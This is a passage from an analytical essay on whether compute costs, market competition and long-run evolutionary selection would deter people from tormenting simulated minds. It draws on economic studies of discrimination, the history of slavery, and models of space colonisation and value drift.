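In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Applying any of these rates to the table above would be a mistake.

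These figures describe the price of a result, and the computation that produces the result changes from year to year. Suppose a new model with 10 billion adjustable numbers scores as well as an old one with 200 billion. The new model needs about a twentieth of the operations for each word, so the price of the score can fall sharply even if each operation costs the same. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to a combination of better algorithms, better hardware and competition between sellers, but only the last two make a fixed computation cheaper.

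Hardware prices have fallen much more slowly. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost about $100,000. Today one chip, or part of one, can provide that speed, and the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s now cost as little as $10,000, the price would have fallen tenfold in six years, or about 1.5-fold a year. After three more years at that rate, the $31,000 annual rent would be about $9,000, compared with $14 if prices fell 13-fold a year.

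Counting operations may understate the progress for minds limited by memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But these figures measure growth in the total capacity of the world's chips, not a fall in the price of using one.

Better software could also make a particular mind cheaper to run. Lu used an established method for RSA-260 but cut the practical cost of its most demanding stage about tenfold by moving to GPUs and tuning the code, with AI agents doing some of the programming, kjfriedo reports. Someone could presumably make a brain simulation more efficient in the same way, without changing the computation it carries out.

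Replacing the computation with a smaller one, as the djinn in Aguirre's story tries to do, is riskier for the buyer. A customer who wants answers loses nothing if a small model gives the same ones as a large model, but a sadist cannot use a benchmark to check whether the smaller program still suffers.

### Computers in private hands

Managers and auditors at a company might ask what a computing job is for, but many millions of people have a computer at home and can mostly run what they like on it. If advanced AI makes the economy grow explosively, there will be far more hardware, and private citizens will probably own a good part of it. There may also be more kinds of mind to run, including copies of human or animal brains and AI systems modelled closely on them. Someone who wanted to torment one could do so alone, and competition between companies would not affect what they did in their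 spare time.

A high-end gaming card does about 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws about half a kilowatt. If simulating a mind takes only 10¹³ operations a second, the card could run ten at once. If it takes 10¹⁵, the card could run one at a tenth of normal speed, so an hour of the victim's experience would take ten hours and, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, cost $1 in electricity. At 10¹⁷, the same hour would take about six weeks and cost $100. That would be too slow for someone who wants to watch the victim react, but someone who only wants the suffering to happen might not mind the wait.

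Memory may be a more serious obstacle. Gaming cards typically have a few tens of gigabytes, and no home computer comes near the 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich's simulation would have required. So it could be a long time before private machines can run a human-sized mind, even if they can handle the arithmetic, though they might be able to run smaller minds sooner.

Where electricity is the only cost, a ban could deter people much more than the price of compute does. Suppose an hour of simulated torture uses $1 of electricity, the penalty is equivalent to a $100,000 fine, and the police catch one offender in every thousand. The expected penalty is $100, which raises the expected cost of the hour from $1 to $101. If the police catch only one in a million, the ban adds ten cents.

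Catching even one in a thousand might be hard. Half a kilowatt is less than a hairdryer uses, so it wouldn't stand out on an electricity bill. A government could require software that checks what every home computer is running, but that would intrude enormously on private life and give whoever controlled the system a dangerous amount of power. Large simulations would be easier to watch for, since a thousand H100s draw about as much power as several hundred homes and somebody has to sell the chips. That would protect the victims of a large operation, but it wouldn't help a victim simulated by one person on a single machine.

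Governments could also try to restrict who may have brain scans or the files of AI systems that might be able to suffer. Few people could build a working mind themselves, so most offenders would have to get one from somebody else. But files are easy to copy, and if such a program leaked, the authorities would probably never recover every copy. That is a reason to work out the rules before anyone builds one. Governments may eventually want closer monitoring of private computers for other reasons, such as preventing people from designing biological weapons. The same monitoring could also be used to find illegal simulations, though the public might not accept it.

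## Whether markets drive out costly cruelty

When torment costs little more than electricity, the economic argument depends on competition to discourage it. Nobody can test this on suffering simulations, but economists have spent decades studying whether competition drives out employers who would rather lose money than hire women or Black people. Such discrimination is a costly taste, a preference that someone satisfies at the expense of profit or growth. If markets reliably eliminate it, they might eliminate expensive cruelty too.

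### Becker's model of discrimination

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). He measured a prejudice by the income a person will give up to indulge it. In a later encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker defended this measure against the objection that it treats hatred as mere behaviour. He suggested that a hatred can't be very strong if the person feeling it is reluctant to spend anything on it.

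Suppose men and women in a trade are equally productive, but men earn $20 an hour and women $16. One employer dislikes working with women and would pay up to $5 an hour to avoid it. Hiring a woman seems to him to cost $21 an hour, so he hires a man and gives up $4 an hour in profit. Another employer would pay only $3 to avoid working with women, so he hires a woman. This is the spending condition again, because each employer indulges his taste only if he would pay at least the $4 it costs.

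The prejudiced employer should eventually lose customers to rivals who are willing to hire women, because they get the same work for lower wages and can cut prices or expand. He may have to close or sell. As his rivals hire more women, they bid up women's wages until the gap disappears.

Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, write down what such an employer tries to maximise:

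U = P × Y(M, F) − W × M − w × F − d × F/M

M and F are the numbers of men and women employed, Y is what they produce, P is the price it sells for, and W and w are men's and women's wages. Everything before the last term is profit, and the last term is the employer's distaste, which grows with the ratio of women to men. The strength of that distaste is d. An employer without it (d = 0) keeps hiring women until the next one would bring in only her wage, w. A prejudiced employer stops sooner, when the next woman would still bring in w + d/M, and so turns down profitable workers.

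Becker argued that competition would remove prejudiced employers from a perfectly competitive market only if there were enough potential employers without the prejudice. Where competition is weaker but newcomers can still enter, one unprejudiced employer may be enough, provided that firms don't become less efficient as they grow. Even where nobody can enter, an unprejudiced buyer could take over a prejudiced owner's firm and run it at a higher profit.

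Takeovers are unlikely to work against cruelty, however. If a firm could earn $1 million a year, but only by hiring people its owner can't stand, it is worth less to him than to a buyer who doesn't mind them, so both would gain from a sale. But if the owner of a firm that could earn the same amount uses $50,000 of its compute each year for torment that he values at $80,000, he gets $950,000 in money and $80,000 worth of satisfaction, so a buyer who cares only about profit can't offer him enough. Hellerstein and colleagues note that Becker made the same exception for employers who favour one group instead of disliking another, although competition for customers might still drive such employers out. Even if the cruel owner did sell, he could use the proceeds to rent compute elsewhere.

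### Firms that can afford their tastes

Becker's figures indicated that monopolies discriminated against Black workers more often than competitive firms did. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) treats this as a puzzle, because a monopoly also loses money by turning away good workers, and anyone who could run it more profitably has a reason to buy it.

Alchian and Kessel's explanation was that governments often limit what a monopoly may earn. Suppose a regulator allows an electricity company a return of 6% when it could earn 8%. The owners can't keep the difference, so the managers may as well spend it on thick carpets, long holidays and colleagues they find congenial. As long as the company earns its 6%, indulging a prejudice costs the owners nothing. If rising costs push the return below 6%, any waste reduces the owners' earnings again, and Alchian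 and Kessel expected the managers to cut back.

Alchian and Kessel tested the idea with a survey of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% of whom were Jewish. Seventy-four of the graduates worked in transport, communications and utilities or in finance, insurance and real estate, fields that Alchian and Kessel considered relatively monopolised. Fewer than 18% of them were Jewish, compared with over 41% of the graduates in other fields. They calculated that chance would produce a share this low less than once in 2,000 tries. The figures don't show whether employers turned Jewish graduates away or the graduates expected hostility and applied elsewhere.

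Alchian and Kessel thought the same reasoning would apply to governments, non-profit organisations and anyone else who controls resources without owning them. An administrator at a state laboratory, for example, has no profit to lose by using the laboratory's computers for revenge. Alchian and Kessel also expected very successful private companies, such as General Motors, to behave a little like regulated ones, for fear that conspicuous profits would provoke the government.

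They even doubted that market pressure would remove a taste that an owner pays for himself. An owner who accepts a lower return to work with the people he prefers is doing much the same as an employee who takes a pay cut for a pleasant office. If he is content with the return, he has no reason to stop.

### What happened when competition increased

The deregulation of American banks provided a good test. In the early 1970s only twelve states let banks open branches freely throughout the state, so many banks had little competition. The other states lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) could therefore measure how bank workers' pay changed after deregulation, relative to that of other workers in the same state, and compare the change with the trend in states that had not deregulated.

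Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%, so women's pay rose by roughly 10% relative to men's. Banks had apparently been sharing their easy profits with staff, especially men, until competition made this harder. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its average level.

*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) also describes a study by Black and Elizabeth Brainerd of import competition between 1977 and 1994. They compared manufacturing industries in which the four largest firms had at least 40% of sales with industries that were already competitive. For every 10 percentage points that imports gained, the pay gap between men and women of similar age, education and race shrank by about 6.6% more in the concentrated industries. They estimate that this effect accounted for about a quarter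 of the gap's decline across all manufacturing over the period. Imports still lowered women's relative pay overall, because the fall in discrimination only partly offset the other effects of trade.

So competition did reduce what employers spent on this taste, but the change took years and was incomplete. Decades after deregulation, *Rent Sharing and the Gender Bargaining Gap* (Coskun, Gartner and Taskin, 2025) still describes finance as an industry where the sharing of profits with staff favours men.

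These studies tracked wages and did not show what happened to individual firms that discriminated. Hellerstein and colleagues looked directly for the profit lost to discrimination in 3,089 American manufacturing plants. Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's sales, those whose share of women workers was 10 percentage points higher had a profit rate about 1.6 points higher, an increase equal to about 6% of the group's average rate. There was no clear relationship among the other plants. Becker's model predicts this pattern, since only firms with some protection from competition can afford to turn down profitable workers.

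Hellerstein and colleagues then followed the plants from 1990 to 1995 to see whether those employing few women fell behind or changed hands, and found little sign of either. In their most detailed comparison, plants whose share of women was 10 percentage points higher had 0.4 points less sales growth over the five years, give or take about 4 points. That margin leaves room for a moderate penalty for employing few women, and they warn that five years may be too short to see one. Still, the plants with few women seem to have given up a noticeable part of their profit for years without falling visibly behind, and a sadist running one could probably have given up as much for the sake of cruelty.

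New firms have smaller reserves. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2010) followed 29,935 Austrian start-ups, which averaged 11 employees. They took an unusually low share of women for the industry as a sign that the founder was prejudiced. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share. The median firm survived 6.25 years. Firms with unusually many women survived no longer than typical ones.

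A low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. A founder who hires five people without regard to sex will sometimes end up with five men. Weber and Zulehner reasoned that such accidents are rarer in larger firms, so the link between a low share of women and closure should be stronger there, and it was. They also checked whether firms did worse when they hired few women only because few women were looking for work in their region and industry. The results were in the same direction but much less precise.

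Losing 18 months is a serious penalty, but a prejudiced founder still stays in business for nearly five years. Some of the most male-dominated firms hired more women over time and survived. Others closed, but new prejudiced founders kept replacing them. In Weber and Zulehner's model, these new founders keep the pay gap open indefinitely, even though the market keeps removing the firms that discriminate most. Austria's actual pay gap was large and had been roughly stable for decades.

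*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) measures prejudice more directly. In 2004 Pager and her colleagues sent teams of three young men, one Black, one white and one Latino, to apply for jobs in New York with equivalent fictitious CVs. Of the 139 employers she could later trace in a business database, 33 had discriminated against the Black applicant. By 2010, 36% of those 33 had gone out of business, compared with 17% of the rest.

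The first figure represents only about a dozen closures, and Pager could not establish that discrimination caused them. Employers who relied on gut feeling in hiring may also have relied on it when investing, and bad investments could have closed their firms. But even if discrimination caused all the extra closures, almost two-thirds of the employers who discriminated were still in business six years later, after a financial crisis that had bankrupted a record number of firms.

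### From prejudice to cruelty

Becker didn't expect competition to end discrimination completely. A few of the more extreme nineteenth-century advocates of free markets had hoped it would end most economic discrimination and hatred, but he observed that both had survived. One reason is that people who faced competition from minorities often asked their governments for protection and got it. Another, according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, is that customers may be prejudiced too, so even an unprejudiced employer can lose money by hiring fairly.

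Markets would probably be less effective at removing cruelty to simulated minds than at removing discrimination in hiring. A prejudiced employer may continually pay extra on a large part of its payroll, while a cruel one could do a great deal of harm with a share of its budget as tiny as the RSA-896 job would have taken. If economists struggle to detect a penalty for turning away profitable workers, a loss that small is unlikely to sink a company, although small losses might add up over very long periods.

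Workers can also leave. Becker pointed out that a small minority might lose hardly any pay even if most employers were strongly prejudiced, because the few unprejudiced ones could hire them all. In that case the market protects the workers without changing anyone's mind or putting anyone out of business. A simulated victim can't leave for a kinder owner, so its treatment depends on the one person who controls the machine, however many decent people run other computers.

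Prejudice was common and often respectable, so there were always plenty of prejudiced founders to replace those who failed. If sadists are much rarer, fewer would replace those who go bankrupt. That would reduce the number of victims, but mostly because sadists are rare rather than because of market competition.

### The slave owner's financial interest

Defenders of American slavery made a similar economic argument. They said it was in an owner's interest to treat the people he enslaved well because he had a lot of money tied up in them. The abolitionist Theodore Dwight Weld answered this and other objections in *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), a collection of testimony about how owners treated the 2.7 million people then enslaved in the United States.

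Weld replied that people often act against their interests, as a drunkard does when he keeps drinking. Anger, revenge, lust and the love of power can overcome the love of money, and people mostly want money to satisfy their other desires. An owner in a rage would not stop to work out what the man in front of him might sell for. In the spending condition, v can rise far above its usual level for an hour, which is long enough to do terrible harm. Some slaveholders elsewhere killed slaves to show that they could afford the loss.

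He also argued that an owner could be extremely cruel without losing money. Financial interest gave the owner a reason to preserve, at most, a person's ability to work and their price. A thin switch causes sharper pain than a club but less lasting damage, so an owner could hurt someone with it every day without reducing either.

Owners' financial interest did not protect everyone who was enslaved. Those who were old or incurably ill cost more to keep than they could earn, so their owners stood to gain from their early death. A farmer who hired an enslaved worker for a year wanted as much labour as possible in that year, and the owner bore most of the loss from any lasting injury. Overseers whose pay depended on the size of the crop had a similar reason to drive people too hard.

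Weld also wrote that someone who holds human beings as property stops regarding them as persons and can watch them suffer with complete indifference, though he would be horrified to see white people beaten the same way. People who own minds as computer files might find it even easier to regard them as property.

Economic historians have since shown that slave owners paid close attention to money, but this did not make them gentle. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman portrayed planters as businessmen who had reason to use the whip in moderation. Their evidence included the diary of the Louisiana planter Bennet Barrow, which recorded 160 whippings over two years. They presented this as an average of 0.7 per worker per year. Herbert Gutman pointed out in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that it also meant a whipping every four and a half days, often enough to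 keep everyone on the plantation aware of the threat. Much of this cruelty was instrumental, because owners whipped people to get more work out of them.

The deaths of enslaved children show how little the prospect of a distant profit could protect them. Richard Steckel estimated in *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986) that enslaved infants and young children died at about twice the rate of American children in general. He attributed many of the deaths to poor nutrition and to the heavy work that owners demanded of pregnant women. Owners put the immediate cotton harvest ahead of the survival of children who would have been worth a good deal to them in fifteen years.

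The protection was weaker still where owners could easily buy replacements. Slave traders landed more than 2 million Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies, yet fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were living there when slavery ended in the 1830s. Traders landed only about 400,000 in what is now the United States, where the enslaved population had grown to nearly 4 million by 1860. Disease and the brutal work of producing sugar explain much of the difference, but some Caribbean planters also thought that buying another adult from a slave ship was cheaper than keeping people healthy enough to raise children.

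### Victims that cost nothing to replace

The owner of a simulated mind would have even less to lose than those planters. Suppose an enslaved man would have sold for $1,000, and a savage beating had one chance in 20 of permanently disabling him. The beating would have cost his owner an expected $50, plus the work lost while he recovered. If torment left a simulated mind unable to function, its owner could delete it and start again from a saved copy. The owner would lose only the running time, which might cost a few dollars an hour on a rented processor or a few cents on an idle one.

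Weld pointed out that some kinds of torture did little damage to the victim's value, and torturing a digital mind does none if its owner has a saved copy. The owner can also keep one copy earning money while another suffers. An owner with only one copy and no way to make more would still have a reason to be careful with it, but backing up a valuable file is easy.

Software could also make cruelty that began in a fit of rage last much longer. Someone beating another person gets tired, and a slave owner who calmed down might regret the expense. A simulation keeps running until somebody stops it. An owner who rented the processor would be reminded of the simulation when the monthly bill came, but he might forget for years about one running on a spare machine at home.

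## Small and postponed spending under long-run competition

A loss too small to hurt a company this year can still compound. Over centuries, actors who waste even a little on cruelty might fall further behind those who waste nothing, until they have little influence. Whether that happens depends on how much they spend and when.

### Futures without luxuries

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers could grow faster than the economy until most of them earned barely enough to keep running. Such minds might hand over one function after another to specialised modules, because a mind that did its own arithmetic would be less efficient than one that used a specialised module. Eventually nobody conscious might remain. Or they might stay conscious but do only drudgery, since anyone who stopped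 to joke, dance or fall in love would fall behind competitors. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out.

Tormenting simulated people for pleasure is also a hobby, so competition this harsh would presumably eliminate it along with dancing. The drudges might be miserable, but their suffering would be instrumental.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a similar selection effect may eventually determine how people behave at the frontier of space settlement. He returned to the idea in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which describes a wave of colonists spreading out from Earth about a million years from now, after technology has stopped improving. Each group settles a star or another resource-rich place and uses it to build and launch new "seeds" that travel onward. The only people at the leading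 edge are descendants of those who moved fastest at every earlier stage. They spend very little on luxuries because that would leave fewer resources for the next launch. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

### The cost of spending a fixed share

Suppose an actor reinvests all its income and its resources grow at a rate g. If it starts with R₀, it has R₀e^(gt) after time t. A rival starts with the same amount but spends a fraction c of its income on cruelty. It reinvests only 1 − c, so it grows at the rate g(1 − c) and ends up with R₀e^(g(1−c)t). Dividing the second amount by the first gives the rival's relative size:

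e^(−gct)

The table uses a growth rate of 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth in world output above this rate "explosive".

| Share of income spent on cruelty | Size after 100 years, relative to a non-spender | Time until it is half the non-spender's size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00003% | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 5% | 23 years |
| 1% | 74% | 231 years |
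| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 23,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 99.997% | 2.3 million years |

Selection therefore works strongly against agents that spend a large share of their compute on gratuitous suffering simulations, but has almost no effect on those that spend a small share. Yet even a small share of a planet-sized computer could simulate a vast number of victims.

The penalty can also be measured as a delay, since the spender reaches every size that the non-spender reaches, only later. After a century, someone who spends 10% is ten years behind, and someone who spends a millionth is 53 minutes behind. The delay is the same even if growth speeds up as an actor gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether accelerating growth could let the country that leads in AI pull away from all the others. In a race like that, a ten-year delay would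 probably mean losing, but a 53-minute delay would matter only if growth became extraordinarily fast.

Growth also can't continue forever. At 30% a year, a century multiplies the non-spender's resources about ten trillion times. If the world's energy use grew by that factor, it would reach roughly half the sun's output. The spender's relative size also equals G^(−c), where G is the factor by which the non-spender has grown. Even if G were 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, someone who spent a millionth on cruelty would end up less than 0.02% smaller than someone who spent nothing.

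An actor can fall behind its rivals and still grow. Bostrom points out that a group can be outcompeted by losing its resources and dying out, or merely by having its share of the total keep falling. In the table's second row, the cruel actor is only a twentieth of its rival's size after a century but about 500 billion times as large as when it started, so it could torment more victims every year even as its share falls.

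The formula also compares the cruel actor with a rival who spends nothing on pleasure. Spending on gardens and opera slows growth just as much as equal spending on torment. If a cruel actor spends 1% of its income on torment and reinvests the rest, while a kind one spends 10% on gardens and opera, the cruel one will be about 15 times as large after a century. This kind of competition favors actors who reinvest more, so it removes cruelty only where cruel actors reinvest less than everyone else.

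### Expanding first and spending later

A cruel actor can avoid even this penalty by waiting. Suppose one sadist spends 10% of his income on torment for a hundred years and then spends everything he has left on it. Another reinvests everything for a hundred years and then spends it all on torment. At 30% growth and constant prices, the second buys about 18 times as much torment in total. Someone who cared only about the total would wait even if he had no competitors.

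The researcher Carl Shulman worked out this strategy for a kind civilisation. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up with the Locusts by expanding at almost full speed until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then starting to create happy lives.

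Keeping their goal would barely slow the Eudaimonians. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes there and launch them. Each probe needs an AI system, star charts and a huge store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. The instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that. Since data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggested that the extra data might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

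The argument doesn't depend on the Eudaimonians being kind. An instruction to fill the galaxies with tormented minds need not take more storage than one to fill them with happy minds. Probes carrying the cruel instruction at close to the speed of light would arrive less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion years.

Whether four days would matter depends on how close the race is. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that whoever occupies a place can keep it, because the occupants could destroy its resources before an invader got them. The first to arrive therefore keeps the place, and very small advantages count. He calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, delaying the launch by a year is worthwhile if it increases speed by about a billionth. If two civilisations differed only in the cruel instruction, the cruel one could lose every race by a few days.

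Real rivals wouldn't be so evenly matched. Shulman expected the uneven spacing of stars, meteorite impacts and other accidents to matter far more than a trillionth of a probe's speed. One side would probably also have more resources, which Sandberg shows could let it send the same probes to the same places faster, so a cruel civilisation with slightly more resources would beat a kind one.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far the race can go, because it carries distant galaxies away from us. Sandberg estimates that a probe travelling at the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now at most about 15 billion light-years away, so a small difference in speed can't keep widening the gap forever. Sandberg's probes also cross vast distances in a single trip, which gives selection only a few generations to act on, whereas Hanson's colonists make many short hops.

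Hanson accepted most of Shulman's argument but noted that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The colonists must compete as hard as everyone else and start enjoying their winnings only once they have fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it. This may be less of an obstacle for machines, since designers could program a probe to be patient instead of having to find patient people.

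Hanson had already described something similar. In his account of the frontier, colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a few resources behind for people who want to settle down, because competition selects against this "only weakly". Since a developed settlement isn't worth conquering, those who stay can hold their territory indefinitely. What happens there depends on the goals the passing colonists left behind. Hanson thinks these could be fairly arbitrary, so they could include cruel ones.

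### Selection for patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a hopeful conclusion from this kind of reasoning, that selection would favour patience. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want to do with them later. Patient investors tend to end up richer than impatient ones, and people who care what governments will be like in a century will use their political influence accordingly. Such patience is rare in nature because animals don't work backwards from distant goals and can't pass their exact goals on to their young, but Christiano thought machines might be able to do both.

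He expected this to make the future more altruistic. Most selfish wishes concern a person's own near future, so they should lose influence over time, and the long-term wishes that remain seemed to him mostly decent.

Selection for patience would work against some sadists as well. A man who wants the thrill of hurting someone tonight gains nothing from an investment that pays off in a thousand years. But someone who wants more suffering to exist, whether or not he is around to see it, can wait as long as any altruist.

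Hanson also expects competition to favour actors who can plan far ahead, though in *Long Views Are Coming* he stresses how rare they have been. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring only after a lot of cultural selection, and today's organisations can reliably manage only modest plans lasting a few years. Longer lives might not help much, because even an immortal can put the short run first. If he is right, few people alive today could carry out a plan for the distant future, whether cruel or kind.

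### A model with fanatics

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that patient people can want terrible things. To show what might follow, he uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track how the shares of different groups in a population change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of people in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which that group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises if it spreads faster than average and falls if it spreads more slowly. The selection formula above is a special case in which two groups start at equal size and spread at the rates g and g(1 − c), so the ratio of the second to the first after time t is e^(−gct).

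In Crawford's example, 1% of people care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values. They spread at a rate of 1.5. Another 0.2% are fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something very different, and they spread at 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the short term and spreads at 1. The equation gives the following shares:

| Time | People who share Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
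|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |

The fanatics eventually take over almost completely, though early on Christiano seems to be right. By time 5, the group with his values has grown tenfold, and people who care only about the short term are losing ground. The fanatics overtake the group with Christiano's values at about time 5.4. The unit of time could be a year or a decade, depending on how fast ideas spread.

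Crawford made these rates up, and the result depends on them. The model also assumes that everyone has the same influence and nobody can make society's values permanent. Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than its rivals forever, but he finds it just as implausible that people with Christiano's values would always spread faster than every fanatical group. He also thinks a group's influence depends on more than its size. Fanatics may seize power ruthlessly, while more moderate people may gain influence because they are better at cooperating. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about who will shape the future.

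Crawford's fanatics needn't be cruel, but suppose they were, and that cruelty reduced their rate by a tenth, to 1.62. They would still spread faster than the group with Christiano's values, whose rate is 1.5, and would overtake it at about time 13.4 instead of 5.4. A cruel group can outgrow its rivals if its advantage in something else, such as recruiting, is larger than the growth it loses to cruelty.

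### When waiting fails

If competition always forces actors to put everything they have into weapons or further growth, a sadist who postpones torment will never have resources to spare for it. Even without rivals, a sadist who didn't mind waiting might never start, because as long as his resources kept growing, another year's delay would always allow more torment later.

Competition could also continue after growth has stopped, if actors must keep winning back resources they lose. In that case g measures how quickly resources change hands, and the penalty can build up indefinitely. If g were still 30% a year and an actor spent a millionth of its resources on cruelty, its size relative to a rival that spent nothing on cruelty would fall to less than a trillionth of its initial value after 100 million years.

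Much therefore depends on whether actors can defend what they have. Hanson and Sandberg both assume they can. Bostrom is less sure that anyone could hold out indefinitely against more efficient competitors, but he suggests that actors might be able to form permanent alliances, perhaps by scanning each other's minds to check that everyone is committed. Less efficient members of the winning alliance would then be permanently safe. Bostrom is thinking of people with humane interests, but the alliance would also protect any cruel faction that joined it.

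Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could stop selection altogether. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A decent singleton could forbid anyone to create agents with psychopathic tendencies, a measure Bostrom suggests, but a cruel one could spend as much as it liked on torment because it would have no competitors.

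A sadist who postpones his cruelty must also still want it later. If he has a 1% chance each century of losing that wish, he has a 37% chance of still having it after 10,000 years and practically no chance after a million. Computers can guard against accidental changes by comparing copies and correcting errors, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough for minds that learn and improve themselves, since their goals could change in ways nobody predicted. Such changes could also make kind actors cruel.

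People may eventually be able to stop their goals from drifting. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a future in which people can choose their own beliefs and preferences, and a religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of his faith. Someone with a grudge could likewise fix a hatred that would otherwise have faded. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Even at explosive growth rates, anyone who spends one part in 10,000 on cruelty would take 23,000 years to fall to half a rival's size, so if some goals become fixed this century, selection will have had little time to act on them.

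Many sadists would want to watch their victims suffer within their own lifetimes rather than wait. If one of them spends half his income on this, his estate will be negligible within a century compared with that of someone who saved. But he may not care how large his estate will be by then, so the prospect won't deter him, and his victims will have suffered long before selection takes effect. New sadists may also keep appearing, just as new prejudiced founders in Austria kept replacing those who failed.

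Competition might even help to produce them. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge argued that harsh competition usually leads to variety rather than one perfect competitor. Plankton, for example, have competed fiercely for a very long time, but no single super-plankton has taken over the oceans. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge also thinks that anger and envy evolved because they make people punish those who cheat or grow too powerful, and that competing AI systems might develop similar motives if they have to police one another. They might have no use for anger, though, if they could read each other's minds well enough to make cheating impossible.

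## Cruelty for entertainment and its substitutes

If even long-run competition leaves room for small amounts of cruelty, how much occurs will depend on how many people want it and how much they will pay. Researchers can't sell simulated torment to volunteers, but they have offered people milder ways to hurt strangers, sometimes at a price.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), 116 people, mostly students, played a betting game in groups of four. Two players in each group got extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. They ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money. Destroying a pound cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by doing it.

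In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of the players burned someone else's money, and the average player lost nearly half of what they had. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop most of the burning, but the share of players who burned was unrelated to the price. The amount they burned fell only at the highest price, where it was 44% lower than at the other three.

Few players seem to have burned others' money for fun, and envy, fairness and fear seem to explain more of the burning. Players mostly targeted the richest, and those who had missed out on the gifts were keener to burn gifts than winnings from bets. Players who had received gifts expected this and often burned others' money too. One of them explained on a questionnaire that the others were bound to attack, "so I fried them first".

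*Fear the evil eye* describes a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so players didn't have to consider each other's choices. Almost half of them still burned money.

### Pleasure, fear and boredom

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove every motive for harming someone except pleasure. Forty Dutch students earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. Both partners could expect to earn the same, so there was no unfairness to correct.

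Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what had happened. In another version of the experiment, each student also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell how much of the damage was deliberate. Students in that version destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions, and the rate showed no sign of falling over eight rounds. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed this to an emotional pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledged that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

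To test whether people attack only out of fear, later experiments let just one of the two players attack. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the results, which vary a good deal. In a game where a player could pay to wipe out an opponent's earnings, 77.8% did so when both sides could strike, but nobody did when only one side could. In a simpler game, the figures were about half and 4%. In two other experiments, 11% and 15.5% of people destroyed money even though they had nothing to fear. So the share of people who will hurt a stranger for no practical reason could be anywhere from almost none to about one in six, at least when the harm is a small loss of money.

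Some of those people may just have been bored. Participants destroyed significantly less when one team gave them something else to do alongside the game. In another experiment, 22% of participants destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. Neither change affected the price of destruction.

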